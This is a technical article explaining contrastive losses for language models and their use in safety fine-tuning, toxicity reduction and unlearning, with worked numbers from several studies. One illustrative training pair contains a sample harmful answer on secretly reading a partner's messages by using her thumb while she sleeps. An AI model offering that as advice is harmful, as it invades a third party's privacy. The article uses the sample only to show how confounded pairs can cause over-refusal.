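# Contrastive training objectives for generative language models and their effects on behaviour

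## What a contrastive loss does in a model that writes text

Contrastive learning trains a neural network by comparing inputs. The trainer supplies some inputs that match and some that do not, and the network computes for each input a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The loss function (the quantity that training reduces) penalises the network for giving matching inputs distant vectors or mismatched inputs close ones. Engineers developed the method for tasks such as face recognition, image retrieval and text search, which use the vectors directly. A generative language model also computes vectors of this kind to produce text, and researchers have applied contrastive losses to them to change what the model writes.

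### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A decoder-only model, the design behind most chatbots, first replaces each token with a vector, then revises the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer's output is its input plus whatever the layer computes from that input (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*). The vector at one token position in one layer is called a hidden state, so a model with 32 layers computes 3,200 hidden states for a text of 100 tokens.

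Each position draws on the hidden states at other positions through attention. A causal mask limits attention to the position itself and the ones before it. The hidden state at the fifth token can therefore depend only on tokens one to five, and only the state at the final token can reflect the whole text.

The unembedding matrix follows the last layer and has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. To score each token as a candidate for the next position, the model multiplies the final hidden state by that token's row, number by number, and adds up the products. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

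The usual training loss is next-token cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Developers first minimise this loss over a very large body of text. They then fine-tune the resulting weights on far fewer examples, sometimes with a different loss, and usually introduce contrastive losses at this stage.

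Cross-entropy scores one token at a time. *CONT* (An, Feng and colleagues, 2022) identifies two drawbacks of this approach. First, the model learns to predict each token from a correct text, but in use it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Second, the loss scores tokens separately, while people judge a translation or a summary as a whole. A contrastive loss can compare whole texts if each text is represented by a single vector. Pooling is the rule that turns a text's many hidden states into this sequence vector.

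### Anchors, positives and negatives

A phone that sorts photographs by person might hold one picture of a woman on a beach, another of her indoors in poor light, and a third of her sister on the same beach. Compared pixel by pixel, the two beach pictures may well be the closest pair. A contrastive loss can use the first picture as the anchor, the indoor picture as the positive and the sister's picture as the negative. The loss falls as the network brings the anchor nearer to the positive than to the negative.

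Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network on triples of this kind. The network turns a face into 128 numbers, and the squared distance between two faces ranges from 0 for identical vectors to 4 for opposite ones. In a sample of difficult photographs shown in the paper, a cut-off of 1.1 correctly separates every pair of the same person from every pair of different people.

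The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and a language model uses the same operation to compute token scores. It grows with the vectors' lengths and with how closely their directions agree. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by both lengths, which gives a number between −1 and 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a dot product of 50 and a cosine similarity of 1, because they point the same way.

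A margin is the minimum amount by which the negative must be farther from the anchor than the positive. *FaceNet* uses a margin of 0.2, and once a triple meets it, that triple contributes nothing more to training. Losses that use a softmax first divide the similarities by a number called the temperature. If one negative has a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the anchor and another has 0.3, then at a temperature of 1 the loss pushes the nearer negative away about 1.5 times as hard as the other. At 0.1 the ratio is about 55, so the loss pushes almost only on the text most easily mistaken for the positive.

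### From pairs to many negatives at once

*A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) traces the idea of a contrastive loss to work by Bromley and colleagues in 1993, and *Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) dates the modern framework to Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun in 2005. Later authors most often cite the version in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping* (Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun, 2006). This loss pulls similar pairs together at any distance and pushes dissimilar pairs apart only when they are within a set margin of each other. The paper compares the two forces to springs that only attract and springs that only repel, with the repelling springs going slack beyond a set length. Without the repulsion, the network could reduce the loss to zero by sending every input to the same point, a failure known as collapse.

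One experiment by Hadsell and colleagues bears directly on language models, though it used handwritten digits. They took 6,000 images of 4s and 9s, added copies shifted sideways by three or six pixels, and trained a network to place them all on a plane. When they defined similar pairs by pixel distance, the images fell into five clusters, one for each horizontal position. When they also labelled each digit and its shifted copies as similar, position no longer affected where the images were placed. The loss formula was the same in both runs, so the choice of pairs alone determined which property the vectors kept.

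Schroff and colleagues said they used a triplet loss because pairwise losses pull all pictures of one person toward a single point. A triplet loss constrains only relative distance, so one person's pictures can stay spread out as long as everyone else's are farther away. They did not test the two losses side by side, so the advantage they claim rests on this argument.

A triplet still involves only one negative per update. Sohn objected in *Improved Deep Metric Learning with Multi-class N-pair Loss Objective* (2016) that pushing an example away from one class doesn't ensure that it is far from the others, and that late in training most randomly chosen negatives are already far enough away to contribute nothing to learning. The n-pair loss compares the anchor with one positive and many negatives in a single softmax. Sohn used photographs of 333 car models to measure how often the network placed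 a matching car nearer to the anchor than any of 71 non-matching ones. The rate was 49% with a triplet loss, 65% with a triplet loss using deliberately difficult negatives, and 76% with the n-pair loss.

Two years later van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the name InfoNCE for a loss of nearly the same form. The network receives a context and a set of candidates, only one of which follows from the context, and the loss is the cross-entropy of identifying that candidate. *Batch-Softmax Contrastive Loss for Pairwise Sentence Scoring Tasks* (2021) notes that InfoNCE and the n-pair loss are equal up to constants if similarity is a dot product. Van den Oord and colleagues tested their vectors by training a linear classifier on them. On recorded speech, the classifier identified the right sound, out of 41, in 64.6% of cases,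 compared with 27.6% with an untrained network and 74.6% with full supervision.

Contrastive losses were used for images before text. Simko and colleagues date the adoption of the triplet loss for text embeddings to 2019. *SimCSE* (2021) then showed that a positive needs to differ only slightly from its anchor. The method passes the same sentence through the network twice, and the two vectors differ only because of dropout (the random switching-off of some activations during training). Removing that difference made the vectors identical and the results much worse.

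### When the vector is not the product

In all of this work, the model's output was a vector that was used directly. *FaceNet* decides whether two photographs show the same person by measuring the distance between their vectors and comparing it with a threshold. *Deep metric learning using Triplet network* (2014) notes that researchers had often treated a network's internal representations as by-products of classification. The builders of earlier face systems, for example, trained a classifier on known people, took the vectors from a middle layer, and hoped they would also work for people the classifier had not seen.

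In a model that writes text, the hidden vector is an intermediate step. The unembedding matrix turns it into scores, which are used to choose the tokens that users receive. Sohn pointed out that the n-pair loss resembles the softmax loss of a classifier. By this analogy, in next-token training the hidden state is the anchor, the unembedding row of the correct token is the positive, and the rows of all other tokens are the negatives. Next-token training therefore moves a hidden state relative to the rows that determine the output. A contrastive loss between texts instead moves it relative to vectors from other texts, and its formula does not include the unembedding matrix.

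As a result, the hidden states may move in directions that barely change the ranking of next tokens, so the loss falls but the model writes the same text as before. The movement may instead disrupt next-token scores widely, including on texts that nobody meant to affect, because the same weights compute the hidden states of every text.

Sohn's car experiment suggests that networks with similar output accuracy can differ considerably in the geometry of their vectors. A network trained as an ordinary classifier named the model of car correctly 88.7% of the time, and the n-pair network did so 88.4% of the time. In the test with 71 non-matching cars, which depends on distances between vectors, the classifier scored 55% and the n-pair network 76%. These were image classifiers, so the figures apply to language models only by analogy.

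An and colleagues provide more direct evidence from encoder-decoder models, an older design in which one half of the network processes the source text and the other half generates the output. Their 2022 results come from models that are tiny by present standards. Adding a plain InfoNCE term to the normal loss barely changed translation quality, measured in BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. Romanian-to-English fell from 28.21 to 27.79, and German-to-English rose from 34.18 to 34.45.

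The paper's own method did better. It takes negatives from the model's faulty translations and uses a loss that accounts for how bad each one is. It also changes decoding, so that the system chooses among candidate translations partly by the cosine similarity between the source and candidate vectors.

| BLEU score | Romanian to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 28.21 | 34.18 |
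| Plain InfoNCE added | 27.79 | 34.45 |
| Full method of An and colleagues, normal writing step | 30.54 | 34.69 |
| Full method, writing step also uses the vectors | 30.91 | 35.55 |

Most of the gain for Romanian came from training, but more than half of the gain for German appeared only when the system used the vectors to choose its output, which an ordinary chatbot never does. So a contrastive loss can improve the text a model generates, but better-organised vectors do not guarantee better text.

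A contrastive loss can also damage a model's ability to write coherent text, and one safety method does this on purpose. Simko and colleagues describe circuit breaking, a defence that pushes the model's hidden states for harmful text away from where they were in the original model, until it produces incoherent text instead of harmful instructions. To prevent the same damage on ordinary requests, developers commonly add a retention term, a part of the loss that keeps the trained model close to the original on ordinary text.

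### Three uses and four decisions

Researchers have used contrastive losses in three ways to keep models from writing certain content. In *WPN*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small open models to give harmless answers by moving the vector of a response to a harmful prompt toward that of a harmless answer and away from those of several harmful ones. Simko and colleagues used a loss that separates the hidden states of harmful exchanges from those of benign ones, so that disguised harmful requests also fail. To remove knowledge, Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, pushed the vectors of texts that a model should forget away from those of texts that it should retain. They were addressing the opposite mismatch from the one in translation, since a model can stop producing some content while its hidden states still carry it. The models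 in all three studies had eight billion parameters or fewer.

Anyone building such a method has to make four choices, including which texts serve as anchor, positive and negative, and which loss and similarity measure to use. The shifted digits show how much the choice of texts matters. Chen and colleagues used the dot product with a temperature of 1 for one family of models and cosine similarity with a temperature of 0.1 for another, so the same method may need different settings for different models.

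The next choice is how to pool the hidden states. This is less obvious than it is for images because the causal mask means early hidden states contain no information about later text. The last choice is which layer to take the hidden states from. Chen and colleagues used the final layer, right before the unembedding matrix. Tang and Khanna also used late layers because, they argued, the kind of knowledge they wanted to remove is stored there. When they tried earlier layers, the model forgot more, but the loss of general ability outweighed that benefit.

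## Choosing the texts to pull together and push apart

The trainer first decides which text to use as the anchor. This choice affects what the model changes, and some anchors do not involve anything the model has written.

### Kinds of anchor

A trainer can change how a model answers by using the model's own response as the anchor, as Chen and colleagues did. They compared each response with one harmless answer and up to five harmful ones from a public collection of more than 300,000 annotated question-and-answer pairs covering 14,016 harmful questions. They trained on 500 prompts for which a judge model had labelled the original model's response harmful.

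In translation and summarisation, the source text can be the anchor. An and colleagues use it this way in their loss, which falls when a good translation's vector is closer to the source's vector than a worse translation's is.

For unlearning, Tang and Khanna took anchors from the forget set (the examples whose influence they wanted to remove) and made each positive from the same text. Before training, they told a chat model to write five paraphrases of each question, keeping every name, number and date. Each training step used one of the five with the original answer. They also applied dropout separately to the anchor and the positive, and used only dropout where they had no paraphrases. The negatives came from the retain set, the examples whose influence they wanted to keep.

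Trainers can also run the same text through the model and a frozen copy of the original. The copy's hidden state doesn't change during training, so circuit breaking and retention terms both measure how far the trained model's hidden state has moved from it. Or they can sort prompts or whole exchanges into two labelled classes, as Simko and colleagues did with harmful and benign exchanges.

| Anchor | Positive | Negatives | What lowers the loss |
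|---|---|---|---|
| The model's response to a prompt | A harmless answer | Harmful answers to the same prompt | Response vectors that resemble those of harmless answers |
| A source text | The reference translation, or a better candidate | Worse candidates, translations of other texts | Vectors that order translations by quality |
| A text to forget | A paraphrase or dropout copy | Texts to retain | Distance between forgotten and retained texts |
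| The trained model's state for a text | The frozen copy's state, for ordinary text | The frozen copy's state, for harmful text | Change on harmful text only |
| A prompt from one labelled class | A prompt from the same class | Prompts from the other class | Vectors that reveal the class |

With paraphrases, frozen copies and labelled prompts, every text exists before training starts. The loss therefore acts only on how the model represents text it reads, and changes what the model writes only indirectly. Even when the anchor is text the model has just written, training can't adjust how the model writes it in the same way that it adjusts representations.

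### The gradient of a generated anchor

Training uses the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss. Computing it requires every step between the weights and the loss to vary smoothly, but the choice of a token doesn't vary smoothly.

Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.62 as the first word of its response and "Sorry" 0.38, and the system picks the more likely word. A small change in the weights might turn these into 0.61 and 0.39, but the response would still begin with "Sure". Random sampling has the same problem, because for a given random draw the word changes only when the probabilities cross some threshold. The gradient through the choice is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it can't show which change in the weights would have produced a better response.

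The gradient can still reach the weights through the hidden states that the model computes for a finished response, because these vary smoothly with the weights. The update then changes the vector of a response that the model has already written. If that response is harmful, the loss moves its vector toward those of harmless texts, but this does not necessarily make the harmful text less likely.

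The same weights also compute the vectors of the positive and the negatives. Unless the trainer blocks the gradient through these vectors, training can lower the loss by moving the harmless answer's vector toward the harmful response's vector.

Chen and colleagues define the anchor as the model's response but do not explain how the gradient passes through the sampling step. Anyone repeating their work would have to decide whether to generate a new response at each update or reuse an old one. Reusing one is faster, but the stored response gradually stops matching what the model would write.

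An and colleagues describe the procedure more explicitly. In their pseudocode, each training step generates candidate translations with beam search, which extends several likely continuations in parallel, and then scores the candidates against the reference. The pseudocode does not show whether the gradient stops at the generated text. This matters less here because the source text is the anchor and the scores, which only rank the candidates, need no gradient. Generating candidates during training is one reason the method takes two to four times as long as ordinary training.

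*CLICK* (Zheng, Ke and colleagues, 2023) avoids the ambiguity by drawing all its samples from the initial model before training. The loss then uses the likelihood of these fixed texts, which is the probability that the model would write each one. This likelihood varies smoothly with the weights and, unlike a vector's position, directly measures how readily the model produces the text. The drawback is that the samples reflect the model as it was before training. A second round with fresh samples lowered the share of prompts that drew a toxic reply from 8.4% to 5.6%, but somewhat reduced fluency.

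### Hard and easy negatives

A hard negative is one the model can't yet tell apart from a positive, so its vector is close to the anchor's, while an easy negative's vector is already far away. If the anchor is a reply about a lost bank card and the negative is a recipe for soup, the topic alone separates them. The loss is then low from the start, and the model learns little about whether a reply is harmful, rude or wrong.

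The model's own faulty outputs are harder negatives than random texts because they respond to the same prompt, are usually on the same topic, and are assigned high probability by the model. For a German sentence meaning "leave that up to us", An and colleagues compare a random negative, "they sell certificates", with the model's own attempt, "leave that quiet to us". They argue that ordinary training has already moved the random sentences away from the correct translation, so a contrastive loss on them only widens an existing gap. The model's own errors are also the ones users would see. The harmful answers used by Chen and colleagues fall between random texts and the model's own outputs, since they address the right question but come from a dataset.

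Hard examples matter more for some tasks than for others. Simko and colleagues search adversarially for hard negatives, while Tang and Khanna found that hard, random and easy retain texts gave overall scores within 0.012 of each other.

Hard negatives also make labelling errors more harmful. A random recipe is certainly a bad reply to a question about a bank card, but a reply that closely resembles the positive example may also be acceptable. If a classifier wrongly labels it as a negative, the loss pushes the model away from good text.

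### Pairing outputs of similar likelihood

Click, the method of Zheng and colleagues, addresses differences in fluency, which can remain even when both texts come from the same model and answer the same prompt. If the harmless reply is the clumsy one, the loss trains the model to write clumsily as well as harmlessly.

For each prompt in the toxicity task, the system samples 20 replies from the initial model, and a classifier labels each one toxic or not. The system then ranks them by likelihood and pairs each toxic reply with the likeliest harmless reply that ranks below it. If replies 2, 3 and 5 out of six are toxic, then 2 and 3 are both paired with 4, and 5 is paired with 6. Reply 1 is harmless and already likelier than all the toxic replies, so it needs no help. When no harmless reply ranks below a toxic one, the method uses the least likely harmless reply. (The paper's wording describes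 the opposite case, but its formula needs the fallback only in this one.)

The contrastive loss for a pair is

max(0, γ + log P(negative) − log P(positive)),

where P is the likelihood of the whole reply given the prompt and γ is the margin, set to 20 for toxicity. If the toxic reply has a log-likelihood of −30 and the harmless one −34, the loss is 20 − 30 + 34 = 24. It reaches zero once the harmless reply's log-likelihood is 20 higher, which makes that reply about 485 million times as likely. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a weight, to ordinary cross-entropy on acceptable text, which helps to preserve the model's general writing ability.

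The experiments date from 2023, and the largest model had 774 million parameters, so they are history as a measure of what current models do. For toxicity, Zheng and colleagues trained BlenderBot, a dialogue model with 365 million parameters, on conversations in which people tried to provoke unsafe replies. They compared Click with several kinds of method:

- fine-tuning on non-toxic text only
- unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of each token in a toxic text, and Cringe, a contrastive version of it that also works token by token
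- GeDi, DExperts and Director, which adjust the next-token probabilities with extra models or an added classifier

The toxicity score is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 replies was toxic. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. The last column gives the number of distinct word pairs relative to length, and higher values mean more varied text.

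| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic text | 0.450 | 5.23 | 0.40 |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.453 | 6.32 | 0.42 |
| Cringe | 0.437 | 9.06 | 0.42 |
| DExperts | 0.303 | 8.92 | 0.40 |
| GeDi | 0.187 | 7.10 | 0.14 |
| Director | 0.164 | 7.93 | 0.26 |
| Click | 0.084 | 6.48 | 0.49 |

Director and GeDi came closest on toxicity, but their replies were much more repetitive.

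In the second task, GPT-2 Large had to continue a text with a chosen sentiment. After negative prompts, Click produced positive continuations 85.8% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the best alternative. After positive prompts, it produced negative ones 90.6% of the time, compared with 64.0%. On neutral prompts it had little or no advantage over DExperts. The classifier that scored these outputs had also labelled the training samples, which could have inflated Click's scores, but human raters also judged Click's output more positive than that of DExperts in 46% of comparisons and less positive in only 20%.

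The third task was to reduce repetition in a small GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text. Contrasting likelihoods cut the share of repeated word pairs from 69.2% to 20.2% when the model always chose the most likely next token. In the same test, SimCTG, an earlier method that applies a contrastive loss to the hidden-state vectors of individual tokens, cut it only to 67.4%. Contrasting likelihoods also made the model worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, raising perplexity from 24.2 to 31.8.

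Zheng and colleagues tested the pairing rule by keeping the loss the same and instead choosing the harmless reply at random, choosing it at random from those less likely than the toxic reply, or taking the least likely one. They did the same for the other tasks.

| Choice of positive | Toxicity | Perplexity (toxicity task) | Positive text after negative prompts | Perplexity (positive text) | Repeated word pairs |
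|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click's rule | 0.084 | 6.48 | 85.8% | 57.4 | 20.2% |
| Random | 0.105 | 6.48 | 84.0% | 82.2 | 35.0% |
| Random, less likely | 0.105 | 6.87 | 83.8% | 74.0 | 37.3% |
| Least likely | 0.200 | 7.37 | 80.6% | 109.0 | 46.1% |

Choosing the least likely positive did worst on every measure in the table, which supports the argument that a large gap in likelihood makes the loss target the attribute less effectively. The evidence against random pairing is weaker. Random pairs gave the same perplexity as Click's rule on toxicity and only slightly less control over sentiment, though the positive text was much less fluent.

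### Pairs that differ in more than the intended attribute

A positive and a negative can differ by accident in length as well as likelihood, and Click's formula does not correct for length. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, a 10-token reply has a log-likelihood of −6.9 and a 40-token reply has one of −27.7. If the short reply is the positive, the pair already meets the margin of 20 and the model learns nothing from it. If the long reply is the positive, the loss starts at about 41, and half of that comes from the difference in length. Pairing by likelihood reduces this problem because it rarely puts two such replies together.

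The source of the texts can affect the style a model learns. Chen and colleagues had 3,120 items with harmful answers but no harmless one, so they used answers from other, already aligned models. Such models tend to have a recognisable style, so the loss may have pulled responses toward that style as well as toward harmlessness. Chen and colleagues did not test for this.

The texts to forget and the texts to retain can also differ in topic and genre. In one benchmark used by Tang and Khanna, the forget set consists of the Harry Potter novels and the retain set of related articles from a fan encyclopedia. A model can separate these by distinguishing narrative from reference prose, without isolating what it knows about the plot. Their news benchmark is less prone to this problem because it divides BBC articles between the two sets at random.

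Labelling errors can create a difference in topic between the positive and negative texts that correct labels would not. Zheng and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers may overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority groups. If harmless replies about a group keep appearing as negatives, the model may learn to avoid mentioning the group.

A positive and a negative text can differ in several ways at once. For example, for the prompt "How can I read my partner's messages without her knowing?", a trainer might take the positive from a polished chat model and the negative from a web forum.

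| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded pair | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Reading another person's messages without their permission violates their privacy and may be illegal. I would encourage you to talk openly with your partner about your concerns." | "just grab her phone when shes asleep lol" |
| Repaired pair | "Wait until she's home, then ask her to go through the messages with you." | "Wait until she's asleep, then use her thumb to go through the messages yourself." |

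In the confounded pair, the positive has 35 words and the negative has 8. The positive is formal and opens with an apology, while the negative is unpunctuated slang. A model could lower the loss by writing long, formal replies and still explain how to get into the phone. It could also learn to apologise whenever someone mentions messages, which would cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In the repaired pair, both answers have 14 words, the same tone and nearly the same vocabulary, so the main difference between them is whether the partner agrees.

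A trainer who wants the model to refuse such requests can keep the apology as the positive, but then needs other pairs so that length and tone don't predict which text is the positive. Some negatives should be long, polite and harmful. For a harmless prompt such as "How do I move my messages to a new phone?", the apology should be the negative and a useful answer the positive. A useful check before training is to fit a simple classifier on only each text's word count and first few words. If it separates most positives from negatives, the model can use the same shortcut.

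## Choosing the loss

The loss turns the similarities between the chosen texts into one number. The gradient of that number determines how strongly each update pulls the anchor toward the positive and pushes it away from each negative. The strength of these pulls and pushes can differ greatly between losses that use the same texts, and for some losses the gradient never reaches zero.

### The n-pair loss

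Let s⁺ be the anchor's similarity to the positive, s₁ to s_K its similarities to K negatives, and τ the temperature. The n-pair loss is

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)) ].

The fraction is the positive's softmax weight. Each negative also has a weight, with its own term in the numerator, and the weights add up to 1. The loss approaches zero as the positive's weight approaches 1.

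Chen and colleagues use this formula but call the function that compares two vectors a distance, and they list Euclidean distance as an option. The formula only works with a similarity. With a distance, training would lower the loss by moving the model's response away from the harmless answer.

Wang and Liu (2020) derived the gradients in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*. If pᵢ is the weight of negative i, the gradient is pᵢ/τ for that negative's similarity and −(p₁ + … + p_K)/τ for the positive's. Gradient descent therefore pushes each negative's similarity down in proportion to its weight, and pushes the positive's up as strongly as it pushes all the negatives' down combined.

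*Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives the matching result for the anchor's own vector. With dot-product similarity, each update adds a multiple of the positive's vector and subtracts the same multiple of an average of the negatives' vectors, weighted towards the negatives most similar to the anchor. The anchor's length doesn't affect cosine similarity, so with that measure the update changes only the anchor's direction, and a longer hidden state receives a smaller gradient.

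### What the temperature changes

Suppose a response has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the harmless answer and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 to three harmful ones, so one harmful answer is closer to it than the harmless answer is. The loss is 1.41 at a temperature of 0.1 and 1.30 at a temperature of 1. In the table, "force" means the size of the loss gradient with respect to a text's similarity. It pulls the response towards the positive (the harmless answer) and pushes it away from the negatives (the harmful ones).

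| Text | Similarity | Weight at 0.1 | Force at 0.1 | Weight at 1 | Force at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.6 | 0.24 | 7.56 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| First negative | 0.7 | 0.66 | 6.62 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Second negative | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Third negative | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The two losses are nearly equal, but the forces at a temperature of 0.1 are about ten times as large in total, because the gradient contains the factor 1/τ. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 therefore also makes the contrastive loss about ten times as strong relative to any retention term, and the trainer has to reweight the two terms to restore the balance. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales the gradient as a whole, which cancels most of the effect when the contrastive loss is the only term but can't restore the balance between two terms.

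The temperature also determines how the push is divided among the negatives. At a temperature of 0.1, 88% of the push falls on the first negative, so a wrong label on that text would misdirect most of the update. At 1, a quarter of the push goes to the third negative, which is already far away.

At a temperature of 1, the loss can't reach zero. Even if the positive had a similarity of 1 and all three negatives had −1, the loss would be 0.34. At a temperature of 0.1, the same similarities give a loss of almost exactly zero. Loss values from runs at different temperatures are therefore not comparable, and a loss that levels off at 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean training has failed.

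These figures assume cosine similarity. Chen and colleagues used cosine similarity at a temperature of 0.1 for GPT-Neo and the dot product at a temperature of 1 for the OPT models. These temperatures can't be compared directly, because the dot product also depends on the lengths of the vectors, which Chen and colleagues do not give. If every vector in the example had a length of 20, the dot products would be 240 for the positive and 280, 200 and 80 for the negatives. At a temperature of 1, the loss would be about 40, with practically all the weight on the negative at 280, the same as with cosine similarity at a temperature of 0.0025. With a dot product, the model can also lower the loss by making its vectors longer, without changing their directions, once the positive scores higher than the negatives.

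Wang and Liu tested both extremes of temperature on images. As the temperature approaches zero, the loss depends only on the nearest negative and vanishes once the positive is closer than that negative. A network trained on this limiting form learned nothing useful. As the temperature grows without limit, the loss pushes all negatives away equally hard, and the results were clearly worse than with the ordinary loss. They became competitive when Wang and Liu applied the equal push only to the nearest negatives, which suggests that the softmax works because it emphasises hard negatives.

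They also found a drawback to low temperatures. On a standard set of small photographs, a network trained at 0.07 spread the images almost evenly, while one trained at 0.2 kept similar images in clusters. They trained without labels and treated every other image as a negative, so other pictures of the same kind of object became false negatives. Labelled answers reduce the number of false negatives, but a low temperature would still push hardest on any that remained.

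### Triplet losses and margins

The triplet loss replaces the softmax with a cut-off. For an anchor a, a positive p, a negative n and a margin m, it is

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m),

where d is a distance. Until the negative is farther away than the positive by at least m, the loss reduces the first distance and increases the second with equal force. After that its gradient is zero.

For the same four texts, with distance measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity, the positive is at 0.4 and the negatives are at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. With a margin of 0.2, the three triplets have losses of 0.3, 0.1 and zero. The triplet loss pushes the first two negatives equally hard, although the first is closer than the positive and the second is only 0.1 short of the required distance. At a temperature of 0.1, the n-pair loss pushes the first about seven times as hard as the second.

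Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Circle Loss*, show that one formula covers both losses:

L = log [ 1 + Σ exp(γ(sₙ − sₚ + m)) ],

where the sum runs over every pair of a negative similarity sₙ and a positive similarity sₚ, and γ does the work of 1/τ. With one positive and no margin, this is the n-pair loss. As γ grows without limit, the formula divided by γ approaches a triplet loss on the hardest pair. A trainer who chooses between the two is therefore largely choosing how sharply to concentrate on hard negatives and whether to require a margin.

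The margin has to suit the scale of the distance. Schroff and colleagues could use 0.2 for faces because all their vectors had a length of 1. Simko and colleagues do not rescale the hidden states they compare. They use a mix of Euclidean and cosine distance and set margins of 500 and 1,500. A margin of 0.2 would have almost no effect at that scale.

Margins also keep training from increasing distances indefinitely. A loss without a margin could move hidden states for harmful text away from their old positions by subtracting the distance moved. Euclidean distance has no upper limit, so this loss can always fall further, and each extra unit of distance lowers it by the same amount. A retention term may not prevent this, because if another 1,000 units of distance add only 500 to the retention term, the total still falls.

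Simko and colleagues point out this problem in RepBend, an earlier defence against harmful requests. Its distance terms can fall toward minus infinity, so the trainer has to decide carefully when to stop. They were presenting a competing method, but their criticism is mathematically correct. A triplet loss can't fall below zero, and once a triplet meets the margin, moving its negative farther away doesn't reduce the loss further. Cosine similarity sets a different kind of limit, since two vectors can't point further apart than in opposite directions.

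### Circle loss

Sun and colleagues object that the triplet and softmax losses depend only on the difference between two similarities. If an anchor has a similarity of 0.8 to both its positive and a negative, the positive is already close and the negative is much too close, but both losses push the first similarity up as hard as they push the second down. Both losses also treat end points with the same difference as equally good. With a margin of 0.3, similarities of 0.5 to the positive and 0.2 to the negative are as good as 0.7 and 0.4. One anchor can therefore end up with a similarity of 0.4 to its negative while another has a similarity of only 0.5 to its positive.

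Circle loss gives each similarity its own target and a weight that grows with its distance from the ideal value:

L = log [ 1 + Σ exp(γαₙ(sₙ − m)) × Σ exp(−γαₚ(sₚ − 1 + m)) ].

The first sum runs over the negatives and the second over the positives. The weights are αₙ = sₙ + m and αₚ = 1 + m − sₚ, with negative values set to zero. The targets are similarities above 1 − m for positives and below m for negatives. Sun and colleagues treat the weights as constants when computing gradients, so doubling a similarity's weight doubles its gradient, other things being equal.

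With a margin of 0.25, the pair with two similarities of 0.8 has a weight of 0.45 on the positive and 1.05 on the negative, so the loss pushes the negative more than twice as hard as it pulls the positive. For the four texts used above, with γ at 16, the pull on the positive is 10.4 and the push on the first negative is 14.9. The push on the other two negatives is only 0.25 and 0.005, so at this setting Circle loss concentrates on the hardest negative even more than the n-pair loss does at a temperature of 0.1.

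Sun and colleagues tested the loss on images, where its results matched the best methods of the time. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, applied it to a middle layer of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that only look harmful. They used the same margin of 0.25 and scale of 16. They chose Circle loss because it penalises difficult pairs strongly without over-penalising pairs that the model already tells apart.

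The formula given by Lu and colleagues stops pushing similarities apart earlier than the original does. Their weights are sₙ − m for negatives and 1 − m − sₚ for positives, which reach zero at the targets. With their settings, the push on a negative stops once its similarity has fallen to 0.25. In the original, a positive similarity of 0.75 and a negative similarity of 0.25 each still receive a force of 4, and training continues to move them toward 1 and 0 with decreasing force. Anyone reusing the published settings needs to check which version the code contains.

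A limit on the similarities does not protect the model's other abilities. When Lu and colleagues trained the smallest model for five epochs (passes through the data) instead of three, its accuracy on easy science questions fell from 0.75 to 0.70. Their experiments varied the number of epochs and the mix of prompts but always used Circle loss, so they do not show whether it works better than an n-pair or triplet loss would have.

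### Ranked outputs in CoNT

The name "n-pair loss" refers to two different formulas in this literature. Chen and colleagues use it for the softmax over one positive and several negatives. An and colleagues use it for a sum of margin losses over ranked pairs, and call the softmax InfoNCE. When they report that "N-pairs" beats InfoNCE, the losing formula is the kind that Chen and colleagues use. The clearer name for the other formula is ranking-margin loss:

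L = Σ max(0, cos(x, y_worse) − cos(x, y_better) + 0.01 × difference in rank).

Here x is the vector of the source text, and the sum covers every pair of candidate outputs. Two neighbours in the ranking need a gap of 0.01 in cosine similarity to the source, and the first and eleventh need a gap of 0.1. Only pairs that miss their gap contribute to the loss, and each one pulls the better text toward the source and pushes the worse one away with equal force.

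This loss can pull a text closer to the source when the softmax would push it away. Suppose the reference translation has a similarity of 0.6 to the source, the second-best candidate 0.2, the third 0.5 and the worst 0.7. The second-best candidate should be closer to the source than the third and the worst, so two pairs pull it in. The reference is out of order only with the worst candidate, so one pair pulls it in. One pair pulls the third candidate in and another pushes it away, which cancel, and three pairs push the worst one away. The n-pair loss would treat all three candidates as negatives, including the second-best, which is nearly as good as the reference.

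The 2022 experiments with CoNT, the method of An and colleagues, remain useful because they vary the loss and the negatives separately. Most of the models had 60 to 220 million parameters. Training has four steps:

1. The model first trains with ordinary cross-entropy until its loss on held-out text stops improving. Otherwise its own outputs would be too poor to learn from.
2. For each source text, it writes several translations with diverse beam search, a version of beam search that favours varied candidates. These make up three quarters of the 16 or 32 contrastive texts. The rest are translations of other sentences in the batch.
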